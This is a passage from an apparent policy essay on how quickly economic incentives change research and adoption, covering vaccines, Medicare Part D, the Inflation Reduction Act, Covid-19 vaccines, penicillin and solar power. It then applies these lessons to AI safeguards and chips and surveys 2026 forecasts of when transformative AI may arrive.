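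Finkelstein counted new clinical trials from 1983 to 1999 for the six diseases or groups of diseases that these policies covered, and compared them with trials for up to 26 other infectious diseases. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 trials a year for each of the six. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 a year. The rise began about a year after a policy took effect and lasted until the data ended. That delay matches industry estimates that a new trial takes 6 to 18 months to organise. Trials didn't rise beforehand, so it is unlikely that companies lobbied for the policies because they had a new vaccine almost ready.

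Vaccine approvals took much longer to increase than trials did. Finkelstein found no increase in approvals during the first six years of a policy, and 0.3 to 0.4 more a year for each disease from the seventh year. Someone who counted only approvals after five years would have concluded that the policies had failed, even though they had already had a large effect on the number of trials after two years.

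Finkelstein found no effect on patents or on new animal trials. This is weak evidence, because her animal-trial data were much less reliable than her clinical-trial data, and scientists patent a relatively small share of their successful basic research on vaccines. Still, it fits an explanation she offers for the speed, which is that companies had a stock of feasible vaccines "on the shelf" and needed only a better financial reason to test them. Popp explained the first burst of solar patents in a similar way. Many of the new products were also modest. Only about a third to two fifths of the extra trials were for vaccines against a single disease, which usually require a greater technical advance. The rest were for vaccines that combined protection against several diseases in one injection. For most of the diseases, Finkelstein judged the additional innovation socially wasteful, because the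 new vaccines mainly took sales from old ones.

Medicare Part D was a much larger change. Congress passed it in late 2003, and from January 2006 it subsidised prescription drugs that older and disabled people take at home. *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* (Blume-Kohout and Sood, 2008) compared 27 types of drugs. Older people account for nearly all use of dementia drugs, for example, but little use of stimulants for attention disorders. If Part D affected research, trials should have increased most for the drugs that Medicare patients use most.

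More drugs did enter trials, starting in 2004, two years before the programme paid for any prescriptions. For a type of drug with the average share of Medicare patients, 42%, Blume-Kohout and Sood calculate that 37% more drugs than expected entered Phase 1 trials in 2004 and 2005, and 52% more in 2006 and 2007. (They approximated these figures by multiplying the model's coefficients by 0.42. The exact conversion gives 45% and 69%.) Their estimates for Phase 3 are larger, but only about three drugs of each type entered Phase 3 in a typical year, so a few additional trials are a large percentage increase.

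A new drug can't go from the laboratory to Phase 3 in a year, so the Phase 3 trials must have drawn on work that companies had already done. Blume-Kohout and Sood give the example of cholesterol drugs. Six entered Phase 3 in 2007, compared with two or three in earlier years, and only one of the six was a new compound. The others were new combinations or versions of medicines already on sale. The total number of drugs entering trials didn't rise significantly above its earlier trend, and the number of Phase 3 trials fell for the types of drugs that older people seldom use. Part D seems to have moved effort from one group of patients to another, at least in its first four years.

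*Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) examined whether science eventually followed drug development in the decade after Part D began, using scientific publications on 129 groups of diseases. A one-standard-deviation increase in a disease's exposure to Part D raised drug development by about 20%. Publications rose by 7%, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The number of drug candidates for Alzheimer's disease rose from about 20 to 60, while publications on the disease continued to move in parallel with those on inflammatory skin diseases, which Part D hardly affected. Only company scientists responded clearly, publishing 23% more by the tenth year, mostly on applied work connected with trials and products.

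University researchers do respond to changes in how common diseases are. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2008), in *Is Medicine an Ivory Tower?*, used a database of 16 million biomedical publications and found that medical research shifts towards diseases that spread as a population ages or gains weight. The two findings are compatible because having more patients makes a disease more important to academics as well as companies, whereas better insurance for the same patients mainly makes treatments more profitable, which has little effect on an academic's grants or reputation. A market incentive may therefore have a quick effect on products that are nearly ready but almost none on the research that would supply the next ones. Byrski and colleagues conclude that governments may need to fund that research separately.

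### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 is a test of the opposite case, in which policy makes some drugs less profitable. It lets Medicare negotiate lower prices for drugs it spends a lot on. The lower price can apply nine years after approval for small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, and 13 years after approval for biologics, which are large molecules made in living cells. The Act also limits what a Medicare patient pays for drugs to $2,000 a year, which should increase sales, so even the direction of its effect on research isn't certain in advance.

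The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of new laws for Congress, expected the Act to reduce the number of new drugs by about two between 2023 and 2032, five in the next decade and eight in the decade after that. *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments* quotes this forecast, which assumes a small effect and a very long lag. Nobody could check it against approvals by 2026, because a drug that entered Phase 1 the month after the Act passed would normally reach the market after 2030. Researchers have therefore looked at spending and trials, and they disagree about the Act's effect.

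Frank and Graham (2025), in *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions*, compared large drug companies that earned a large share of their 2019 revenue from Medicare with those that earned a smaller share. If the Act discouraged research, the companies most dependent on Medicare should have cut back most. Through the end of 2024, those companies had, if anything, increased their research spending more than the others, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two ways Frank and Graham measured it. They also note that the industry's trade association told a court that the Act would drastically slow innovation, while AstraZeneca's finance chief told investors that the effect would be "manageable".

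The National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), an industry body, found a decline in trials of drugs that the FDA had already approved. *The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development* explains that companies run such trials to find new uses for a drug, often close to the age at which it becomes eligible for negotiation. They would therefore have less time to profit from the result. NPC (2026) reports that industry-funded trials fell after the Act passed but government-funded trials did not, and that the fall was larger for small-molecule drugs. *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Zheng, Patterson and Campbell, 2025) compared small molecules with biologics within cancer research, using data up to August 2024. One would expect these contrasts if the Act caused the decline, since a general shortage of money or patients should have affected all the groups.

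The largest estimates come from Vital Transformation, a research firm with industry backing. It found that among smaller companies, early-stage trials of small-molecule drugs fell by 70% after the Act and investment in them fell by 50%, according to BioSpace's *Part D Drugs Almost Doubled in Cost Since Launch*. It found no clear result for large molecules. Part of the fall probably has another cause, because biotechnology investment boomed during the pandemic and then dropped as interest rates rose in 2022. Research that the economist Rena Conti presented to the Senate found little evidence of a meaningful fall in venture capital for new drugs.

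Most of these studies have a funder with an interest in the answer. Frank and Graham had support from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that favours lower drug prices. But their results and the council's don't necessarily conflict, because a large company can keep its research budget the same while moving money from pills to biologics, or from new uses of old drugs to new drugs. There is fairly good evidence that some companies changed which trials they run within about two years, but no good evidence yet that they do less research overall.

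China's government negotiated large cuts in drug prices but added the drugs to public insurance in return, so many more people could buy them. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared trials of new drugs with trials of vaccines, which the policy did not affect. It found that the policy increased drug trials by 0.56 per disease per year, despite the lower prices.

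### Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the usual example of a pipeline moving far faster than normal. In May 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed, which funded several vaccines at once and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which would work. *Preparing for Launch*, an Institute for Progress essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang, credits the program with a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed.

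The figure is right if it is measured from the first injection of a volunteer in March 2020 to emergency authorisation in December. Finkelstein's average for the same period is seven to eight years. The 2020 figure excludes the laboratory work before March and the wait for full approval, which came only in August 2021. The table compares the usual durations with those of Moderna's vaccine, from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to emergency authorisation.

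| Stage | Usual duration | Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work before the first human trial | 2 to 8 years | 2 months |
| First human trial to start of Phase 3 | 4 to 5 years | 4 months |
| Start of Phase 3 to application | About 40 months | 4 months |
| FDA review | 6 to 12 months | 18 days |

The laboratory stage accounts for roughly a fifth to a half of the time saved, and Warp Speed can't have caused that part because it didn't exist yet. Much of the time saved in 2020 came from years of earlier research, which let Moderna design a vaccine within days. Outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, had led scientists to identify the spike protein on the virus's surface as the right target. By 2017 they had found how to hold the spike in the shape that produces the best immune response. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown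 in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, so that the body would tolerate it better.

Funding helped more in the later stages. It let companies prepare each trial before the previous one finished, and recruit about 30,000 people for Phase 3 in three months. It also paid for factories to make doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have thrown the doses away. In normal times this would be a poor use of a company's money, but a month's delay in a pandemic cost far more than a few wasted factories. The companies still had to complete the trials, but they removed the pauses between steps and postponed some follow-up until after authorisation.

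Part of the speed of Phase 3 came from the spread of the virus itself. Moderna's plan called for about 150 cases of Covid-19 among its volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. If 0.5% of a placebo group of 15,000 fall ill each month, that makes 75 cases a month, and the trial reaches 150 in about two months. If the disease is ten times rarer, the same trial takes 20 months. More funding could not have produced the same speed for a rare disease.

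Within Warp Speed, research money was not sufficient for speed, nor was it strictly necessary for a rich company with a buyer. Novavax and the partnership of Sanofi and GSK each won around $2 billion, but the FDA didn't authorise Novavax's vaccine until July 2022, after manufacturing problems, and Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate theirs after older volunteers responded poorly. Pfizer took no research money from the programme. It accepted an order worth nearly $2 billion that the government would pay only if the vaccine won authorisation, and it finished first, with a design that its German partner BioNTech had based on years of work with messenger RNA. Every fast developer had a technology that was nearly ready.

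### Penicillin, and the cost of changing field

Penicillin had a similar history. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody purified the active substance in useful amounts, and for ten years few people tried. By 1940, a team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain had extracted enough to cure infected mice. In February 1941 they gave it to their first patient, a policeman, who improved but died after the supply ran out.

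That summer Florey took the mould to the United States, where the government coordinated its own scientists, universities and competing drug companies. They found a better nutrient for the mould and a more productive strain, and learned to grow it in deep tanks instead of shallow bottles. American output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 1,600 billion in 1944, in time to treat soldiers wounded in Normandy. Wartime money and organisation took the drug from one patient to mass production in a little over three years, after the promising discovery had sat mostly unused for more than a decade. Florey's team had struggled to raise even small grants, so more money in the 1930s might well have brought penicillin forward by years.

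Money had less effect where the science wasn't ready. During the war, the American and British governments also had about a thousand chemists try to make penicillin without the mould. They failed, and John Sheehan found the first dependable method only in 1957. Experienced brewers and fermentation engineers could help grow the mould in tanks, but the chemists attempting synthesis first had to work out the molecule's structure, and then lacked reactions gentle enough not to destroy it.

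An emergency also draws in people who have never worked on the problem, and they tend to be less effective. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill et al., 2025) measured how far researchers moved from their previous work by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in their earlier papers. For inventors, it compared the technical categories of patents. Across millions of papers and patents, the further people moved, the less likely their new work was to be among the most cited in its field. This penalty has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared among the many scientists who turned to Covid-19 in 2020. Papers on the virus attracted a great deal of attention, but those by researchers whose earlier work was far from the topic attracted less than those by researchers who had already worked on related topics.

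Citations are an imperfect measure here, since a physicist who helps a hospital ventilate its wards may save lives without writing a paper that anyone cites. Still, the result suggests that doubling the number of people on an urgent problem probably yields less than twice as much good research at first, because the newcomers know less about it. Dugoua and Gerarden similarly find that existing specialists supply most of the quick response to higher energy prices. A funder who expects an emergency can reduce the penalty by paying some people to work on the problem beforehand, as grants for coronavirus research did before 2020.

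## How long new energy technologies take to spread

Adopting a new source of electricity can take as long as all the research and development before it, because someone has to pay for the equipment, build it and connect it to the grid. The new source also usually competes with power stations that still work. An approved drug, by contrast, reaches patients through doctors and pharmacies that already exist.

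Old power stations are hard to displace because they last for decades and their owners have already paid for them. Power from a new solar farm can cost less than power from a new coal plant but more than the fuel and upkeep of an old one. If power stations last 40 years and their total capacity stays the same, a rule that applies only to new ones covers 2.5% of capacity after one year and 25% after ten. According to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), most new energy infrastructure in many regions is already clean, and the challenge now is to retire old plants, especially coal plants in Asia.

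New plants also have to wait for permits and grid connections. Greg Nemet, a public affairs professor who has written a history of solar power, thinks slow permits and inspections, and local opposition to large solar farms, are among the main obstacles in the United States now that solar power is cheap (*The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*, Inside Climate News).

Solar power became cheap only after people had bought a great deal of it. Its price has fallen by around 20% with each doubling of capacity, according to *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, a podcast interview by Hear This Idea. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%, but they require about a thousand times the original capacity. That takes 30 years if capacity doubles every three years, and ten if it doubles every year. Research and larger factories also lowered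 the price over the same period, so experience alone can't explain the full 20%. Still, most buyers wait for a low price, which arrives only after others have paid a high one.

### The S-shaped curve and its explanations

The usual S-shaped adoption curve has two standard explanations, which Popp sets out. In the epidemic model, people adopt a technology after learning about it from those who already use it. News travels slowly while there are few users, then quickly, until hardly anyone is left to persuade. If *F* is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, the simplest version is

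dF/dt = bF(1 − F)

where *b* is the growth rate at the very beginning. With *b* at 0.26, the number of users grows by about 30% a year at first. It takes about nine years to go from 1% to 10% of the market, and another eight and a half to reach 50%. At 1%, a year's growth adds only about a quarter of a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for failure. At 50% it adds more than six points.

The probit model explains the same curve by differences between users. The operator of a remote telephone station with no other source of power might pay a great deal for a solar panel, but a homeowner in a cloudy city would not. As panels become cheaper and better, they become worthwhile for more people, which would produce this curve even if everyone had known about them from the start.

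Slow adoption is a problem in the epidemic model, because each new user informs others without being rewarded for it, so the technology spreads more slowly than it should. In the probit model, people who wait may have good reasons to wait. A subsidy speeds up adoption in either case, because it makes the technology worth having for more people. Popp cites a 1995 study by Jaffe and Stavins in which higher energy prices led to better insulation in new American homes, but installation costs mattered more. Paying part of the upfront cost may therefore work better than taxing the alternative.

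### Thirteen technologies from invention to wide use

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, compared 13 technologies, including four ways of generating electricity. They dated invention from the first laboratory test of a prototype, and market entry from the first commercial sale or the first commercial power station. They counted a technology as widespread once the number in use, or the installed capacity for power stations, reached 20% of its peak. The table shows nine of the 13.

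| Technology | Country | Invention | Market entry | Wide use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television | Worldwide | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine | UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| Lithium-ion battery (consumer products) | Worldwide | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone | US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Nuclear power | France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power | Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
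| Combined-cycle gas turbine | UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power | Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car | US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The median time was 32 years for all 13 technologies, 43 for the four that generate electricity and 27 for the rest. The stages before and after market entry each had a median of 18 years. Gross and colleagues suggest several reasons why the electricity technologies took longer, including the long life of power stations, the time engineers need to scale up large units, and benefits such as cleaner air that the buyer can't easily sell.

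These figures are probably too low for a typical invention. The sample leaves out inventions that never caught on. For technologies still growing, Gross and colleagues used the latest count as the peak, so the 20% mark will move later as the total rises. They also included LED lights at 24 years, although LEDs had not yet met the definition. The median of the other 12 technologies is 35.5 years.

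However, the effect of an incentive should be measured from its introduction, not from the technology's invention. German solar power reached the 20% threshold 55 years after the first laboratory cell, but only nine years after the law of 2000 that guaranteed a high price for it. A government that offers a new incentive today can often start with a technology that has already had decades of development. The threshold is also a poor measure of the effect on society, since it is 20% of solar power's own peak, not 20% of Germany's electricity.

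### How solar power became cheap

Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. It turned about 5% of sunlight into electricity. The company wanted power for remote telephone equipment, but according to MacroPolo (2021), the cells were so expensive that they had virtually no market apart from NASA's satellites.

*How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet 2019) attributes the later fall in price to contributions from several countries in turn. The table shows the main policies and the stage each mainly affected. Some of the figures come from a lecture by Nemet.

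| Start | Policy | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | About $2 billion of American research funding over ten years, and early government purchases | Research and development | Better cells and more solar engineers |
| 1994 | Japanese rebate of about half the cost of a rooftop system, falling to zero over ten years | Early adoption | Panels on about 200,000 homes |
| 2000 | German law guaranteeing a high price for solar electricity | Adoption and manufacturing | A fourfold larger market for panels |
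| 2011 | Chinese guaranteed price | Adoption on a very large scale | The world's largest solar market from 2013 |

The oil crisis prompted both the American programme and the burst of solar patents. The programme attracted engineers from the space programme and the electronics industry, and Nemet reports that some people think today's devices are mostly what those engineers had developed by the end of that period. In 1981, however, the government cut its solar research budget by 90%. Japanese electronics companies kept the technology in production during the 1980s by selling it in small products such as toys. These products needed no subsidy, because people buying a toy that runs without a battery don't compare the cost of its power with the price of grid electricity.

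Japan's rebate showed that households would buy panels if the government covered part of the cost. Germany's law went further by guaranteeing a price for the electricity itself. The Germans had studied a Californian scheme from the early 1980s, which guaranteed wind farms about twice the wholesale price for ten years and attracted about $2 billion of private investment. A guaranteed price removes much of the uncertainty about future revenue that may have slowed inventors in Popp's data.

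German demand also paid for factories in China. In 1994 Zhengrong Shi, a Chinese engineer working in Australia, visited China with his thesis adviser to look into making solar panels there, and they concluded that it was impossible. In 2001 Shi tried again and founded Suntech with about $5 million. Suntech was listed in New York within about four years and became the largest solar company in the world. When European subsidies shrank after the financial crisis, China created its own market with a guaranteed price like Germany's. Germany's incentive for buyers had thus led to cheaper manufacturing in China, a result German politicians are unlikely to have planned.

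The world's solar generation grew from 256 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 2,778 in 2025, according to the energy think tank Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Solar's share of the world's electricity was 8.7% in 2025 (bne IntelliNews, *Renewables top global energy growth for first time in 2025*, 2026) and passed 10% in the first half of 2026, up from 5.6% three years earlier (pv magazine, *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says*, 2026). The International Energy Agency expects solar output to rise by about another 600 terawatt-hours in 2026 (Xinhua, *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source*, 2026), which would bring the share for the whole year to about 10%.

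Solar power took about 50 years from the American research programme to supply a tenth of the world's electricity. It took 26 years from the German law and 15 from the Chinese guaranteed price. The shorter figures don't show what those policies could have done alone, since each relied on panels that earlier purchases had made cheaper. Ember calculates that 81% of the growth in wind and solar generation since 2000 occurred in the last ten years. In 2010, the German law would have appeared to have had very little effect on the world's electricity supply.

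Nemet thinks much of the delay was avoidable. In the Hear This Idea interview, he counts about 35 years in which governments did little with solar power: the 15 years before the 1973 oil crisis, another 15 between the American cuts and Japan's rebate, and about five after the financial crisis. He guesses that steadier support could have recovered about half of that time, making solar power cheap 15 or 20 years earlier.

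Nobody can test this guess, and it may be optimistic. Solar manufacturers relied on silicon, equipment and expertise from the computer industry, which had less of all three in 1965 than in 1995. But if even ten of the 35 years were avoidable, the historical lag partly reflects how often governments lost interest. Under Premise 1, such lags are a property of innovation itself, which the solar record only partly supports.

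### When adoption is fast

Combined-cycle gas turbines became widespread in Britain five years after they entered the market there. These power stations use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. From 1975 to 1990, a European rule restricted the use of natural gas for generating electricity. After the rule ended and Britain opened its electricity market to competition, companies built gas plants so quickly that people called it the "dash for gas". Manufacturers had been selling large units in other countries since 1970, so British companies could buy a proven product, and they could connect it to the existing grid. The change in policy had a large effect on physical infrastructure within five years, but this happened 41 years after the technology was invented.

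Grid batteries have recently spread even faster in some places. In Bulgaria, they met 24% of evening electricity demand in the first half of 2026, up from almost nothing three years earlier, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage unlocks the era of ‘anytime solar’* (2026). The California Energy Commission (2026) reports that California built up more than 21,000 megawatts of battery capacity in under a decade. The cells had already been developed for decades in consumer products, and Ember estimates that battery costs fell by 45% in 2025 alone. Batteries also arrive from the factory nearly complete, whereas most of a large power station has to be assembled on site.

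Researchers disagree about how typical such cases are. Gross and colleagues recount that Benjamin Sovacool argued in 2016 that energy transitions can be quick, citing French nuclear power as one example. Arnulf Grubler and others replied that the quick cases mostly involved direct substitutes, technologies already proven in other markets, or obvious benefits to the buyer. Part of the dispute is about when to start counting. French nuclear power was fast if one counts from the start of the main building programme, but it took 39 years from invention by Gross and colleagues' definition.

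### What carries over to AI

A new training method or software safeguard avoids most of these delays. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update it for every customer at once, without waiting for old equipment to wear out. It also doesn't need to increase production a thousandfold to make copies cheap. Updating is harder when people have downloaded a model and run it themselves, since each user must choose to install the new version.

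The epidemic model also explains little when the adopters are a few leading laboratories that read each other's papers. The probit model is still relevant, because a laboratory may know all about a safeguard and still decline to use it if it makes an AI model slower or less useful. A subsidy, a liability rule or a customer's demand could change that decision quickly, while more publicity might not. Safeguards that hospitals, banks or government offices have to apply may take longer to spread, because these organisations may need new contracts, procedures and training. Gross and colleagues found that products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years to spread, compared with 35.5 for products that created a new market. The second group had only four products, so the difference is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that new institutions take time.

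AI chips and data centres are closer to energy equipment. A data centre needs a building, a power supply and usually permits, and a redesigned chip takes time to reach production. Once the new chip is on sale, its share of the stock depends heavily on how fast the stock is growing. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, a safety feature required in all new chips is in half of them after one year and three quarters after two, even if nobody discards an old chip. In the earlier example of power stations with a 40-year life and no growth, a feature required in all new stations would take 20 years to reach half of them. Energy lags are therefore a better guide to how long a data centre takes to build than to how long old chips would remain the majority.

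Physical defences against the misuse of AI would probably spread more slowly than chips. One example is air disinfection, which uses filters or ultraviolet lamps to make it harder for a disease to spread indoors, including one designed with AI's help. The devices are small and factories can mass-produce them, as with solar panels. But someone has to install them building by building, and much of the benefit goes to visitors and strangers who don't pay for them. Even equipment that is easy to replace can spread slowly. LED bulbs went on sale in Britain in 2002 and fit ordinary lamps, but according to Gross and colleagues they made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016.

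Gross and colleagues conclude that, for climate policy, governments should put at least as much effort into spreading technologies that exist or nearly exist as into research on new ones. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a defence needed within a few years. A government with that deadline would do better to buy large numbers of filters and lamps already on sale than to fund the invention of a better lamp, unless the existing ones don't work well enough.

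## How soon transformative AI may arrive

Premise 2 of the case against steering is that transformative AI will probably arrive in the late 2020s. But forecasters have different events in mind, and some of these would still leave considerable room for steering. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six deadlines that people conflate, including the date when an AI system first has some capability, the date when AI affects the physical world, and a "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

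### Which milestone would end which kind of steering

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*, defines several milestones for AI capabilities. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), an "Automated Coder" exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. A third milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

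Automated coding would only slightly reduce the ability to steer research. Courses that train software engineers for safety work would lose much of their value, because researchers would need fewer programmers. But people would still choose which experiments to run, and grants could still influence those choices.

Fellowships, university grants and prizes for individuals steer research by drawing people into a field, and they would stop working if there were a superhuman AI researcher. The direction of research would then depend on what the owners of the AI systems told them to study and how much computing power they gave it. Taxes, liability rules and purchase commitments could still influence the owners, who would have costs and customers. A funder could also pay for computing power instead of salaries. But if research became several times faster, a legislature would hardly have time to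 write a new rule, so only the rules already in force would make much difference.

AI that outperforms experts at all white-collar work could also replace the managers who respond to incentives. A fine would still influence a company that controlled its AI systems, but it would not affect systems that nobody controlled.

A visible economic transformation would probably come later still. This is the deadline for steering AI towards work that complements employees, since employers can respond to a change in the tax on labour until they have reorganised their work around AI. People need air filters and other physical defences against misuse much earlier, when AI first gives attackers substantial help, which could happen before any of the other milestones.

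After the point of no return, no kind of steering would be possible. Mowshowitz thinks humanity is unlikely to pass it in 2027, but considers this a realistic possibility.

### Current forecasts

Some of the earliest dates come from people who build AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and expected "full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years later (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). In November 2026, Digg reported that he had raised his estimate to 65 percent before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). His co-founder Demis Hassabis now expects AGI,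 by which he means something close to Legg's full AGI, within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's full AGI would follow between late 2030 and late 2033, a year or more after the dates Hassabis gives. OpenAI has set a target, which is not quite a forecast, of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, September 2026).

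Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026) he expects it by 2030. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave Patel a forecast for the coming year in *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects slower progress.

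The latest date in the table below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
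| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Company target of March 2028 |
| Hassabis | 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognition | Within two to three years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
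| Erdil | November 2026 | Runaway progress from AI doing AI research | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI under a demanding definition | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The panel's definition is demanding. The AI must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour, and more than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists. An AI company could have a superhuman AI researcher in its own data centre for years without meeting any of these conditions.

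The median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the median to the late 2050s. This is approximate because the figures are medians of different people's answers. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a slightly earlier median of 2047, on the same assumption.

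The same experts expect large effects sooner than these dates suggest. When the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, the experts gave an average chance of 35% that it would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture, and 11% with the rise of humans. If the Industrial Revolution ranks between electricity and agriculture, their answers imply a 35% to 70% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Apparently many of them think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

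### Why informed forecasters differ by decades

Differences in definition account for part of the gap, and most of the rest concerns how far a trend will continue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple example of extrapolation. They start from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They assume that the extra speed, the uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

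5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought its study was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 4. An uplift of 4 moves the date to September 2027, and 1.2 moves it to May 2029. The threshold matters less, since raising it from 20 to 40 adds only about five months. Even a current uplift of 1.04 with a doubling time of ten months gives early 2034. So someone who expects AGI in 2050 probably thinks that the trend will stop, or that automated coding is still a long way from AGI.

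Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI research using a fixed stock of computers, and each improvement helps them make the next. Progress that would have taken ten years might then take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, because the process could stall early. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He expects that fully automated research would quickly remove the weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for far more data than people use to learn the same thing.

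Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions whether superhuman ability at AI research would carry over to other fields. Such a system may still lack data from those fields, which someone would have to collect there. He finds it plausible that tasks without a clear measure of success will hold AI back, but says he has not thought about this enough to take a firm position. More importantly, he argues that evidence of faster AI research can't settle the question, because a sceptic who always expected AI research to be automated first has no reason to change a forecast for law or management when that happens.

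After that, people would still have to put the AI to use. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan treats AI as a "normal technology", whose effects depend on how people and organisations adapt to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but he allows that this framework could fail if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The slow spread of electricity technologies partly supports his view, although software avoids many of the delays that affect power stations.

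These disagreements can persist even when people expect the same benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster progress on benchmarks. But it notes that someone can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, if they think the benchmarks measure little that matters.

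### How the dates moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. The table shows two of its forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues mainly cited faster progress on METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

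The November update was the most abrupt. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027, mainly because METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland now thought the harder milestone would probably arrive more than two years before his August median for the easier one.

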